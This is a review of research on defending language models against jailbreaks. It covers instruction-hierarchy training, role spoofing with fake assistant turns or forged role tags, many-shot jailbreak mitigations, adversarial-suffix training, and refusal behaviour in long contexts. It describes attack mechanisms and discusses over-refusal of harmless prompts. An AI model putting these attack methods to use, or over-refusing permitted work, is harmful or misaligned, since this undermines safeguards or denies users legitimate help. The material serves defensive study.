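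The probe results concern forged reasoning rather than forged earlier replies, and they cover only four models with 20 to 120 billion weights. Still, they suggest a difficulty for any training against fabricated histories. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an imitation either by perceiving who wrote it or by memorizing what attacks look like. A model that relies on memorized patterns has to become suspicious of all reasoning-like text, including its own. By the same logic, a model that learned to doubt assistant-like text in general would lose track of commitments it had really made.

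### Teaching models to rank their instructions

The best-known training remedy is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It ranks the sources of text in a conversation, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs such as web pages. When a lower source conflicts with a higher one, the model should ignore the lower one, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

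Wallace and colleagues generated two kinds of training example. When instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to give the full answer. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data with SFT and RL and compared it with a copy trained only on general data. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their tests, and by over 30% on jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of training. The model did worse on two over-refusal tests made of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

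Much of this may not carry over to fabricated histories. The ranking puts the model's outputs below the user's messages, but the training data the paper describes places the conflicting instruction in a user message or a web page, never in an earlier assistant turn. A ranking also settles conflicts between instructions, and a false assistant turn usually contains an offer or an agreement instead of an instruction. The harmful instruction comes from the user, who outranks the assistant, so the hierarchy helps only if something above the user, such as a system prompt, forbids the content.

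The jailbreak result is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's appendix, the team put the jailbreak prompts in the system message, which ranks highest in the hierarchy. Following the hierarchy gave the model no reason to ignore them, so the gain may reflect greater general caution.

OpenAI's later version ranks system, developer, user and tool messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies and take the roles in order of rank. If C is the set of replies that satisfies role i's instructions, then:

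Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ C, if any reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both, so the system message takes priority. The ranking doesn't include the assistant's earlier turns. Read literally, it implies that an earlier agreement to do something harmful doesn't constrain the next reply. That would be the right behavior, but the training doesn't target it.

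The team trained GPT-5-Mini with RL on tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. They excluded jailbreaks because no program can grade them reliably. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails wrote the conflicting low-ranked message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it several times. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure.

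| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human attackers who adapt | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Over-refusal test from the same task family (higher is better) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

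The training makes models much safer, but their chat replies get slightly worse, and people would probably notice. One held-out attack resembles a fabricated history. It inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority, and Guo and colleagues report a significant gain against it. That gain doesn't guarantee resistance to fake assistant turns, because they exploit the model's consistency with itself, while a fake system message relies on higher authority.

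Other developers of hierarchy training used preference pairs. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) built 43,380 of them. The instructions conflict in 30,594 pairs and are compatible in the other 12,786, which give the model practice at following lower-ranked text when it should. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and builds the severity of a violation into the training objective.

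### Teaching models to tell real turns from imitations

A ranking is useful only if the model knows which source each piece of text came from. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied how models work this out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). Most of their attacks hid a fake user message inside tool output. In one test, both the real and the fake user asked for harmless office tasks, so ordinary refusals would not affect the result. The models carried out the fake user's task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

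Edelman and colleagues separated two cues that models can use to identify a message's role. Content is the message's style and meaning, and structure is the layout around it, including anything that resembles a role tag. A reliable method would look only for the real special tokens, but the researchers argue that models don't learn it because ordinary training conversations never require it. When every user message both sounds like a user and sits under a user tag, any of the cues gives the right role.

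They then fine-tuned one copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist fake tags. Before this training, the model was completely unable to resist either kind of imitation when asked who had sent a given passage. Afterward, each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training on fake tags gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy to at most 36.2% on a few styles of fake tag and did nothing against imitations of Qwen's own tags.

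A tiny two-layer model trained from scratch suggests why adding one kind of attack to a training set can shift the weakness elsewhere. After basic training on conversations, the model worked out who was speaking from nearby content. Further training against misleading content made it rely more on structure, but it did not distinguish real markers from fake ones, so fake structure began to fool it, which it had not done before.

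These experiments suggest that training against fabricated histories should use many layouts and include imitations in the model's own style. But they tested fake users in tool output, and the same training may work better or worse on fake assistant turns in a user message. Wei and colleagues had already recommended in 2024 that developers train on tampered histories, so that a model would correct its behavior regardless of what it appeared to have agreed to.

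### Training on the fake answers themselves

In two side experiments in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery tried to sharpen the distinction between real and fake assistant text. One trained the model on the fake assistant's harmful answers as well as on the final refusal.

The pair trained the model to predict the fake answers in only some of the attacks, and only after a number of shots. In those attacks, the model had to predict harmful answers after an invented tag and a refusal after its own tag. They hoped this would force it to learn which tag was its own.

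The many-shot curves flattened sharply, but the pair dropped the method as too dangerous. A model trained to produce harmful answers in one setting might also give them in others, such as when a user asks for a dialogue between two characters. The paper describes no test of this, so the concern is unresolved. The concern is reasonable, since the method would require a developer to train a model on large amounts of the text the model is supposed to withhold.

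### Marking every token with its author

The other side experiment marked every token as the user's or the assistant's by adding a vector to the model's internal activity.

Ackerman and Panickssery began without any further training and tried three sources for the vectors:

- a "self-recognition" vector from their earlier work on how a model identifies its own writing;
- the difference in activity between the real user tag and the real assistant tag;
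- the difference in activity between text under the user tag and text under the assistant tag.

None of these stopped the attack without disrupting normal processing, possibly because such signals were new to the model and acted as noise. The pair then added the vectors during fine-tuning on many-shot attacks, so that the model could learn to use them. They also tried a random vector, built to avoid the main directions in which the model's activity varies on news articles, and a vector learned from scratch during training. None of the five kinds reliably beat fine-tuning alone, even in early runs, when worse training data left more room for improvement.

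Finally, they tried teaching the model what the marks meant before the safety training, using random tokens, half marked as the user's and half as the assistant's. The model learned to identify the assistant's tokens perfectly and could pick out the first or last one, but it did poorly when asked whether the user or the assistant had written a marked text. It also became no better at refusing many-shot attacks.

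This result complicates the argument by Ye and colleagues that resistance depends on perceiving who is speaking. The model could read the marks in one task without using them in another, so accurate perception may be necessary for resistance but not sufficient. The evidence comes from one small model, and the marks were added artificially. Several later designs also build role information into every token. Edelman and colleagues note that the developers of these designs report better resistance to prompt injection but don't test them against forged special tokens.

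### Checking the history outside the model

Russinovich and Salem propose two ways for a provider to keep out false turns under real tags. The provider can store each conversation on its own servers and ignore any history the caller sends, which may be expensive with many users. Or it can add to the history a cryptographic signature that only the provider can produce, and reject any history whose signature doesn't match. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, including the order of its turns, or an attacker could move a genuine reply from one conversation to another.

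A blunter option is for the interface to reject assistant text written by the caller. If it rejected only a prewritten beginning of the next reply, callers could still fabricate earlier turns. Rejecting all such text would also stop businesses from supplying example exchanges or moving a conversation from one model to another, unless the provider stored the history itself.

Like prompt changes, these checks don't protect open-weight models that other people run. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into such a model so that it rejects unsigned histories, but don't show how.

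Imitation turns would also pass these checks because they are part of a real user message. Filtering out typed copies of the real tags, the same idea as tag removal, catches only the crudest imitations. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, attacks using OpenAI's own tags succeeded 61% of the time, and most of the failures occurred because OpenAI's interface rejected the attack. Attacks using tags from Llama or Vicuna succeeded 100% of the time.

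Detection inside the model looks more promising. The provider always knows the true source of each message, so Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to read which source the model attributes each token to, and flagged any mismatch. The probe worked best when they trained it on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks. At false-alarm rates up to 1%, it caught more fake user messages in tool output than probes trained on examples of attacks. Asking the model who sent a passage was much less secure, because an attacker could add an instruction to give the wrong answer. Edelman and colleagues also cite Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, which discusses using probes to flag injected instructions. Applying the method to fabricated histories would mean training a probe to find assistant-like text inside user messages, which their published tests don't cover.

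Checking who wrote the earlier replies does not help against a Crescendo attack, because the model wrote all of them. The model has to be able to stop following the direction its earlier replies have taken, which would also protect it against fabricated turns marked with genuine role tags.

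## Safety training data tens of thousands of tokens long

Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks that fit within 8,192 tokens, and Anthropic's targeted training used at most 10 shots. Two groups had worked with longer attacks in 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to stay safe after long runs of harmful examples and reported success against 256-shot attacks, but published few details. Researchers at Fudan University, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab built LongSafety, 17,000 training samples averaging 40,900 tokens, and reported results for six small models.

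All six models chose safe answers more often after LongSafety training. In a controlled comparison on two of them, training without the long contexts produced most of the gain, and the long contexts added only four to five points out of 100.

### Meta's many-shot training for Llama 3.1

Meta extended Llama 3's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens near the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its usual SFT on short conversations then made the model much worse at handling long inputs. Annotators find long documents tedious, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 write most of the long examples, which ran from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. These examples taught ordinary skills such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them. They made up only 0.1% of the best training mix.

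Meta added SFT examples in which the model behaves safely after demonstrations of unsafe behavior in the same prompt. Anthropic's targeted SFT used the same basic idea, but Meta reported a much better result. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the training greatly reduced the violation rate (how often the model's replies break Meta's safety policy), "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks." Meta also reports little or no effect on false refusals and on most measures of helpfulness. Meta used only short conversations for preference training (DPO), so the many-shot examples were probably used only in SFT.

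Meta tested the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on many-shot prompts, which put a made-up chat history of unsafe exchanges before an unrelated final request. It also gave the model questions about long documents whose contents someone could misuse. Overall, the model had fewer violations and fewer false refusals than one unnamed competitor. It was much safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless requests.

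### What Meta did not publish

Meta doesn't say how many many-shot examples it used, how long they were or whether the fake exchanges used real role tags. It also doesn't report a violation rate for the same model without this training or plot NLL against the number of shots. The training may have flattened that curve, or it may have raised the intercept enough to stop attacks with 256 shots. In the second case, a longer prompt should still work. At Anthropic's figure of roughly 300 tokens per example, 256 shots take about 77,000 tokens, which leaves an attacker about 50,000 more tokens in the window.

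The claim about false refusals also has a gap, because Meta did not measure them on many-shot prompts. It normally measures them with borderline prompts, which look harmful but have a safe and helpful answer. It had no such set for many-shot prompts. A suitable test might use a content moderator's prompt with a hundred abusive messages, each correctly labelled, followed by one more to label. A model trained to treat long runs of harmful text as a sign of attack could wrongly refuse this prompt.

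Outsiders can't check the results because the benchmarks are internal to Meta. The many-shot test may also be fairly easy, because its final request is unrelated to the examples. Anil and colleagues found that this mismatch weakened the attack in most categories.

Results for the smallest Llama 3.1 model are less encouraging. Many-shot attacks often worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, before any further training, and in the 2026 SafeEnd study. The model had presumably received Meta's long-context safety training, since Meta writes that it gave this training to its "models". Size may explain part of the difference. Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to reach similar safety, and that smaller models had more trouble telling harmful requests from borderline ones.

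### LongSafety's three kinds of context

Huang and colleagues sorted long-context risks by how much of the context is harmful and built training samples for each category. Every sample pairs a long prompt with a safe reply.

In the "query harmful" samples, the context is harmless and the risk lies in the question. The team built five such training tasks, mostly by adding background text to existing questions. For one task, a model extracted keywords from safety questions, and the team put the matching Wikipedia introductions before the questions. For another, they put 10 to 30 sets of ordinary conversations before a safety-related dialogue. The other three tasks attach reference material to legal questions, medical exam questions and requests to attack a political topic. The medical task rewards the correct answer, so a safe reply is not always a refusal.

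The "partially harmful" samples contain harmful statements hidden in 4,000 to 100,000 tokens of unrelated text. The team placed the statements at depths spaced 5% apart, so the model had to notice them wherever they appeared. In one of the two tasks, the model is asked directly about the hidden statement. In the other, the text mixes a character's crimes with good deeds, and the model is asked to list only the crimes.

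"Fully harmful" contexts contain harmful material throughout. Huang and colleagues found these the hardest to collect, and their training set has only one such task, the many-shot jailbreak. Each sample contains 10 to 200 harmful dialogues followed by a final exchange with a safe reply. The longest has about three times as many shots as the longest attack Ackerman and Panickssery trained on, and 20 times as many as the longest Anthropic trained on. The dialogues came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. The team used the rejected replies as harmful examples and the chosen ones as safe endings. Raters may have rejected a reply only because the other was better, so some of the shots may contain little harm.

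The team fine-tuned six open-weight models on at most 32,000 tokens per sample. The average sample is longer than that, so they must have shortened or dropped many of them. Training ran for 1,000 steps of eight samples each, or 8,000 samples, which is less than half the dataset. On the two models the team tracked during training, safety scores rose quickly for the first 400 steps (3,200 samples) and then levelled off. Ackerman and Panickssery also saw gains level off at a few thousand examples.

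### Safe-response scores

To test the models, the team wrote LongSafetyBench, which has about 1,000 questions in ten tasks, five of which also appear in the training data. A typical question offers four answers. One misunderstands the task, one misses the relevant information, one recognizes the danger but is still unsafe, and one is safe and relevant. The model's choice is the letter to which it gives the highest probability, and the safe-response score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses the safe answer. Random guessing among four answers would score about 25.

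The table gives the scores with prompts cut to 32,000 tokens, then splits the change between the tasks that were in the training data and those that were not:

| Model | Before | After | Change on trained tasks | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 50.6 | +0.5 | +12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 | 52.2 | −4.3 | +8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 66.5 | +3.2 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 | 42.8 | +4.2 | +7.3 |
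| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 | 47.2 | +2.0 | +9.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 | 56.3 | +2.5 | +11.5 |

All six models improved overall, but even the best one chose an unsafe or useless answer a third of the time. They also improved more on the new tasks than on the ones they had trained on, the opposite of the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues see the gains on new tasks as evidence that the training generalizes.

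The models may also have become more likely to refuse in general. Two of the new tasks ask about crimes in novels, for example how a victim could kill the criminal and escape the law, and a refusal counts as the safe answer. Among the trained tasks, the medical questions require a correct answer, and a refusal counts as a failure on the crime-listing task. A general shift toward refusing would therefore raise scores on the novel tasks but lower them on crime listing. The team did not run a standard over-refusal test, so this remains a guess.

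Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.5 to 43.5 on partially harmful contexts, although Huang and colleagues write that all the models improved on all three kinds of context. Every model improved clearly on fully harmful contexts, the kind closest to many-shot attacks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.9 to 41.9 and Qwen2.5 7B from 54.1 to 71.2.

After this training, none of the six models got worse on average in any group of ability tests. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.2 to 67.8. On long-input tests, its LongBench score rose from 39.9 to 44.6 and its LongBench v2 score fell from 30.4 to 28.8.

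### How much the long context adds

The most informative experiment in the paper separates the effect of the long contexts from that of the questions and answers. Huang and colleagues made a short version of LongSafety with the same questions and replies but no long context. For many-shot samples and other strings of dialogues, they kept only the last dialogue. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of ordinary long-context tasks, so that both resulting models had trained on long inputs. They also mixed two existing sets of short safety data with LongAlign in the same way.

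| Training data (each mixed with LongAlign) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety without the long contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The two existing safety sets barely helped. The short version of LongSafety raised scores by 7.2 points on Llama and 7.6 on Qwen, and the full version added another 4.1 and 4.6. The long contexts therefore account for a little over a third of the total gain, and the rest came from the choice of questions, the replies and the ordinary long-context data.

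A difference of about four points is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 questions, treating the two scores as independent. The similar gap on both models makes chance less likely, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

The extra points also reflect more than length, because removing the context changes the task. A many-shot sample without its examples is an ordinary harmful question, and a question about a hidden statement makes little sense without the document. The short version may even have taught the model to describe crimes from a text it couldn't see. A fairer control would keep a shortened version of each context, such as five harmful dialogues instead of 200. The long version would probably have a smaller lead over that control.

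LongSafety alone scored 50.6 on Llama, almost the same as the short version mixed with LongAlign, but on Qwen it scored 66.5, well ahead of every mixture. So a developer with little long safety data might do nearly as well on some models by combining short safety data with ordinary long tasks, provided the questions cover the right risks.

The long contexts made a much larger difference on a test of short attacks, SALAD-Bench's attack-enhanced set, which disguises harmful requests with known jailbreak methods. Llama scored 5.9 before training, 13.8 after training on the short version of the data and 33.7 after training on the full version. Qwen scored 7.3, 14.7 and 35.7. The model may learn from the long samples to find a harmful request among other text, which would also help when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak template, but the team did not test this explanation.

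### Tests at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens

Huang and colleagues also ran the benchmark with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, two and four times the training length. The table gives the gain in safe-response score from the training at each limit:

| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.4 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.4 | +7.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +15.1 | +15.0 | +15.0 |
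| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6.0 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | +6.3 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| InternLM3 8B | +7.9 | +7.2 | +7.5 |

Five of the models kept most of their gain or increased it, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. At the longest limit it scored 50.7 with the training and 49.3 without it, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. Its score with the training hardly changed with the limit, but its score without it was about six points higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

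One would expect safety to get worse with length, so that rise may come from how the benchmark handles length. At the 32,000-token setting, the team cut text from the middle of longer prompts, which could remove a hidden statement or other text needed for the right answer. If the higher settings only raise the cutoff, prompts that already fit stay the same length. The average benchmark prompt is 41,900 tokens, so most prompts in the 128,000-token test would be far shorter than 128,000 tokens. This would also explain why the scores at 64,000 and 128,000 are nearly identical.

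The results therefore support the view that some of the training's effect carries over to prompts longer than those used in training, but they are weak evidence about prompts that fill a 128,000-token window. Padding every prompt to the full length would give clearer evidence.

### Choosing a safe answer and writing one

Multiple-choice scoring makes the results easy to reproduce with little compute, but a model that can pick the safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one. This limitation matters most for many-shot attacks, because the benchmark asks for a single letter at the end, which breaks the pattern of harmful replies. Its score for fully harmful contexts also pools the many-shot questions with the two tasks about crime novels, so it doesn't give a success rate for many-shot attacks.

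Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of multiple choice, the shortage of fully harmful training data, and their focus on long inputs with short outputs. The benchmark's 100 many-shot samples average about 27,500 words, long enough for a serious test. Running the trained models on those prompts and judging the responses would show whether 200-shot training works where Anthropic's 10-shot training fell short.

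### Training on short suffixes to stop longer ones

Training on long samples takes a lot of compute, so developers would benefit if training on short attacks also protected against long ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that it does for adversarial suffixes, the tuned strings that Anil and colleagues had also added to many-shot prompts. But their "long" attacks have suffixes of up to 120 tokens, less than half the length of a single typical example in Anthropic's many-shot prompts.

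One study used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training. The GCG algorithm searches for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse the request with that suffix attached. Training also includes ordinary instructions, so that the model stays useful. The search takes more computation as the suffix grows. On Llama 3 8B, training took 13.1 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.2 hours with 50-token ones.

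The paper's main claim is that to defend against suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows like the square root of M. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training. A mathematical model and experiments on five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights support this claim.

The mathematical model is a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts a number from N examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M more examples and shifts each one by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible. After training against M_train altered examples, the error under an attack with M_test of them is at most of the order of:

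d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

Here d is the number of values in each example. Only the last term depends on the attack's length. Multiplying M_test by four multiplies that term's numerator by 16, and doubling M_train multiplies its denominator by 16, so the limit stays the same. The real error may be much lower than this upper limit.

The experiments used six training suffix lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and eight attack suffix lengths, from 5 to 120. The success rate of GCG attacks had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of suffixes up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. However, the correlation doesn't establish that the square root is the right form, because a plain ratio of the two lengths would also rise with longer attack suffixes and fall with longer training suffixes.

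Protection against other attacks was less consistent. For two other suffix methods, the relationship held on only some of the models. Against PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request in ordinary language, training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 84% to 42%, while training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. The trained models also became less useful, although their answers stayed close to or above the level of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

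The rule probably doesn't extend to many-shot attacks. The mathematical result assumes that the attacker's part of the prompt is not much longer than the original part, whereas a many-shot attack can put hundreds of examples before one short request. If the rule applied directly to shots, Anthropic's training on 10 examples should have protected against attacks with around 100, but that training raised only the intercept. Fu and colleagues tested neither many-shot prompts nor long documents, so their experiments don't show whether the rule holds for them.

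### Long safety data since 2025

Later projects have added long material to safety training on a smaller scale. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a small fine-tuning set of multi-turn attack dialogues in which a jailbreak research paper stays in the context throughout.

Adding long but ordinary prompts doesn't necessarily improve safety. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports an RL experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a safety classifier as the reward. Adding questions that require reading several Wikipedia documents made the model slightly more helpful, but its average harm score after training was 0.05, compared with 0.03 without them. Both scores were well below the 0.16 measured before this training. The researchers suggest that longer prompts may make learning less stable.

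RL on long attacks also needs a scorer that can judge replies to very long prompts. *LongRM* (2025) describes a reward model built for long inputs, but only 1,000 of its roughly 11,500 training samples concern safety. *LongGuard* (2026) studies how safety classifiers fail when harmful content sits inside long text, and proposes fixes that involve no further training. Its test set is synthetic, and it lists building more realistic long-context data from natural interactions as future work. A classifier that misses harm in long text would be a poor scorer for RL because it could rate a model's harmful replies as safe.

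## How refusals hold up as context grows in 2025 and 2026 models

Most long inputs are documents, code, search results or hours of conversation, and contain no harmful examples. Several groups have measured how such inputs affect models that had only their developers' safety training, without the long-context training added in the earlier experiments. As the text grew, some models refused more, some refused less and one stayed about the same, a less regular pattern than the many-shot power law. Part of the change came from models losing the ability to do the task at all. Models failed more consistently when a text implied a harmful aim without stating it.

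### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email account. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful and harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come from the padding and not from the difficulty of the task. The table shows what happened when they put random tokens after the task:

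| Model | Advertised context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
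| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok 4 Fast comes from a contradiction in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section describes it as half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. The 10-point drop for DeepSeek-V3.1 is also uncertain because the paper reports it at 200,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's context window.

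Fewer refusals did not generally help an attacker. Grok 4 Fast's scores collapsed on both harmful and harmless tasks, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting level. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose performance held up best under the padding. Its score on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens, possibly because it refused slightly less often. Weaker refusals therefore matter most in models that can still work in a long context.

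Placing random tokens after the task is a harsh and unusual test. Real agents mostly accumulate text before a new request, and both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast degraded more slowly when the padding came before the task. GPT-4.1-nano also did better with fiction or Wikipedia articles as padding than with random tokens, and did worst when the padding was other tasks it had to ignore.

A small share of the refusals came after the agent had used a tool, and this share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses at the third step may already have gathered information or sent a message, but a plain refusal rate still counts this as a success.

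### Refusals from a model that has lost the thread

Safety tests usually count any refusal of a harmful request as a good result, even though a model may refuse because it can no longer find what it needs in the text. A judge may not be able to distinguish this from a refusal made because the request is harmful.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured refusals where safety was not at issue. He generated a reference book about an invented universe, so that no model could have learned its facts in training, and asked questions about portions of up to 512,000 tokens. Some questions contained a false statement, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometers wide when the text gave 412,000. The right reply was to correct the number. The table shows how often each model declined to answer these questions at different lengths:

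| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | Not tested |

All five models refused more often as the input approached their context limit, though the increase was not always steady. They almost never agreed with the false statement. If the questions had been harmful, Claude Haiku would have appeared to become far safer as the input grew.

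Forgetting explains only part of the rise. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy on plain factual questions fell to 38% in one text format and to between 82% and 87% in the other three. But at 64,000 tokens, every model still answered at least 98% of those questions correctly, while Claude Haiku already declined 70% of the questions that contained a false statement. It could find a fact when asked but often would not use the same kind of fact to correct the user. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Each length used only 20 questions with a false statement, repeated three times in each of four formats, but the jump from 0% to 89.6% is too large to be noise.

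In the agent study, GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks as its score on harmless tasks halved, so some of the new refusals probably came from confusion. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. The fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals is equally ambiguous, because a model that can't follow a task may neither refuse it nor carry it out. A refusal rate at long context is therefore hard to interpret without a score on harmless tasks of the same length.

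### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models refuse a harmful aim that no single passage states. (This is a different group from the Fu and colleagues who studied adversarial suffixes.) The study tested 15 models on two versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request outright in the text, while the other required the model to infer it by combining information from different places. A second model judged the replies, counting a reply as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request.

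The table gives the share of safe replies for eight of the models and the average for all 15. The figures for implied requests average the three kinds of inference that the team tested:

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Implied, no added text | Implied, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-next 80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
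| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Except for Gemini 3 Flash, these models handled stated harmful requests almost perfectly, even in a long text. All of them did much worse when they had to infer the request. GPT-5.2, the best of the 15 at 64,000 tokens, still fully carried out about a fifth of the implied requests.

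Lost capability is unlikely to explain the drop. Garbled or incomplete replies counted as safe, so a model that could no longer follow the task would have scored as safer. Fu and colleagues also tested this with harmless versions of the same puzzles. GPT-oss-20b solved 95% to 100% of those that required inference. At 64,000 tokens it solved every harmless puzzle of the hardest kind, but only 40% of its replies to the harmful versions were safe. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. The models could usually work out the aim but failed to treat it as a reason to refuse.

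### How much of the drop comes from length

Averaged over the 15 models, the gap between stated and implied requests was already 45 points with no added text, and it widened to 53 points at 64,000 tokens. Nearly all of the decline on implied requests came in the first 16,000 tokens, when the average fell from 55% to 43%. Qwen3-next 80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at 64,000 tokens than with no added text.

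In February 2025, Lu, Cheng and colleagues also found that content can matter more than length. Their benchmark, *LongSafety*, is separate from the 2024 training set of the same name. It has 1,543 documents, averaging 5,424 words, each paired with an instruction that invites an unsafe reply. They gave the instructions to 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with and without the documents.

Every model was less safe with the document, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. With a document, the team asked each question twice, once with the instruction first and once with it last, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. Without a document, the model had to pass only once. The last column below shows the score a model would get if the document had no effect and the two replies were independent:

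| Model | No document | With document | Expected from the scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two replies to the same question are probably not independent, so the true expected score lies between the first and last columns. The scoring rule could still explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the collapse of the two small models.

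Lu and colleagues then varied the documents for four models. Documents on the same subject as the instruction lowered safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the relevant document grew longer. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words or so and changed little after that. These differences suggest that a defense tuned on one model's response to length may not suit another.

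### More reasoning and more safety training

The team that studied implied requests also tested two possible remedies. The first was to let the model reason for longer before answering. GPT-oss-120b has three reasoning settings, and its share of safe replies to implied requests rose with each:

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
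| High | 92% | 63% |

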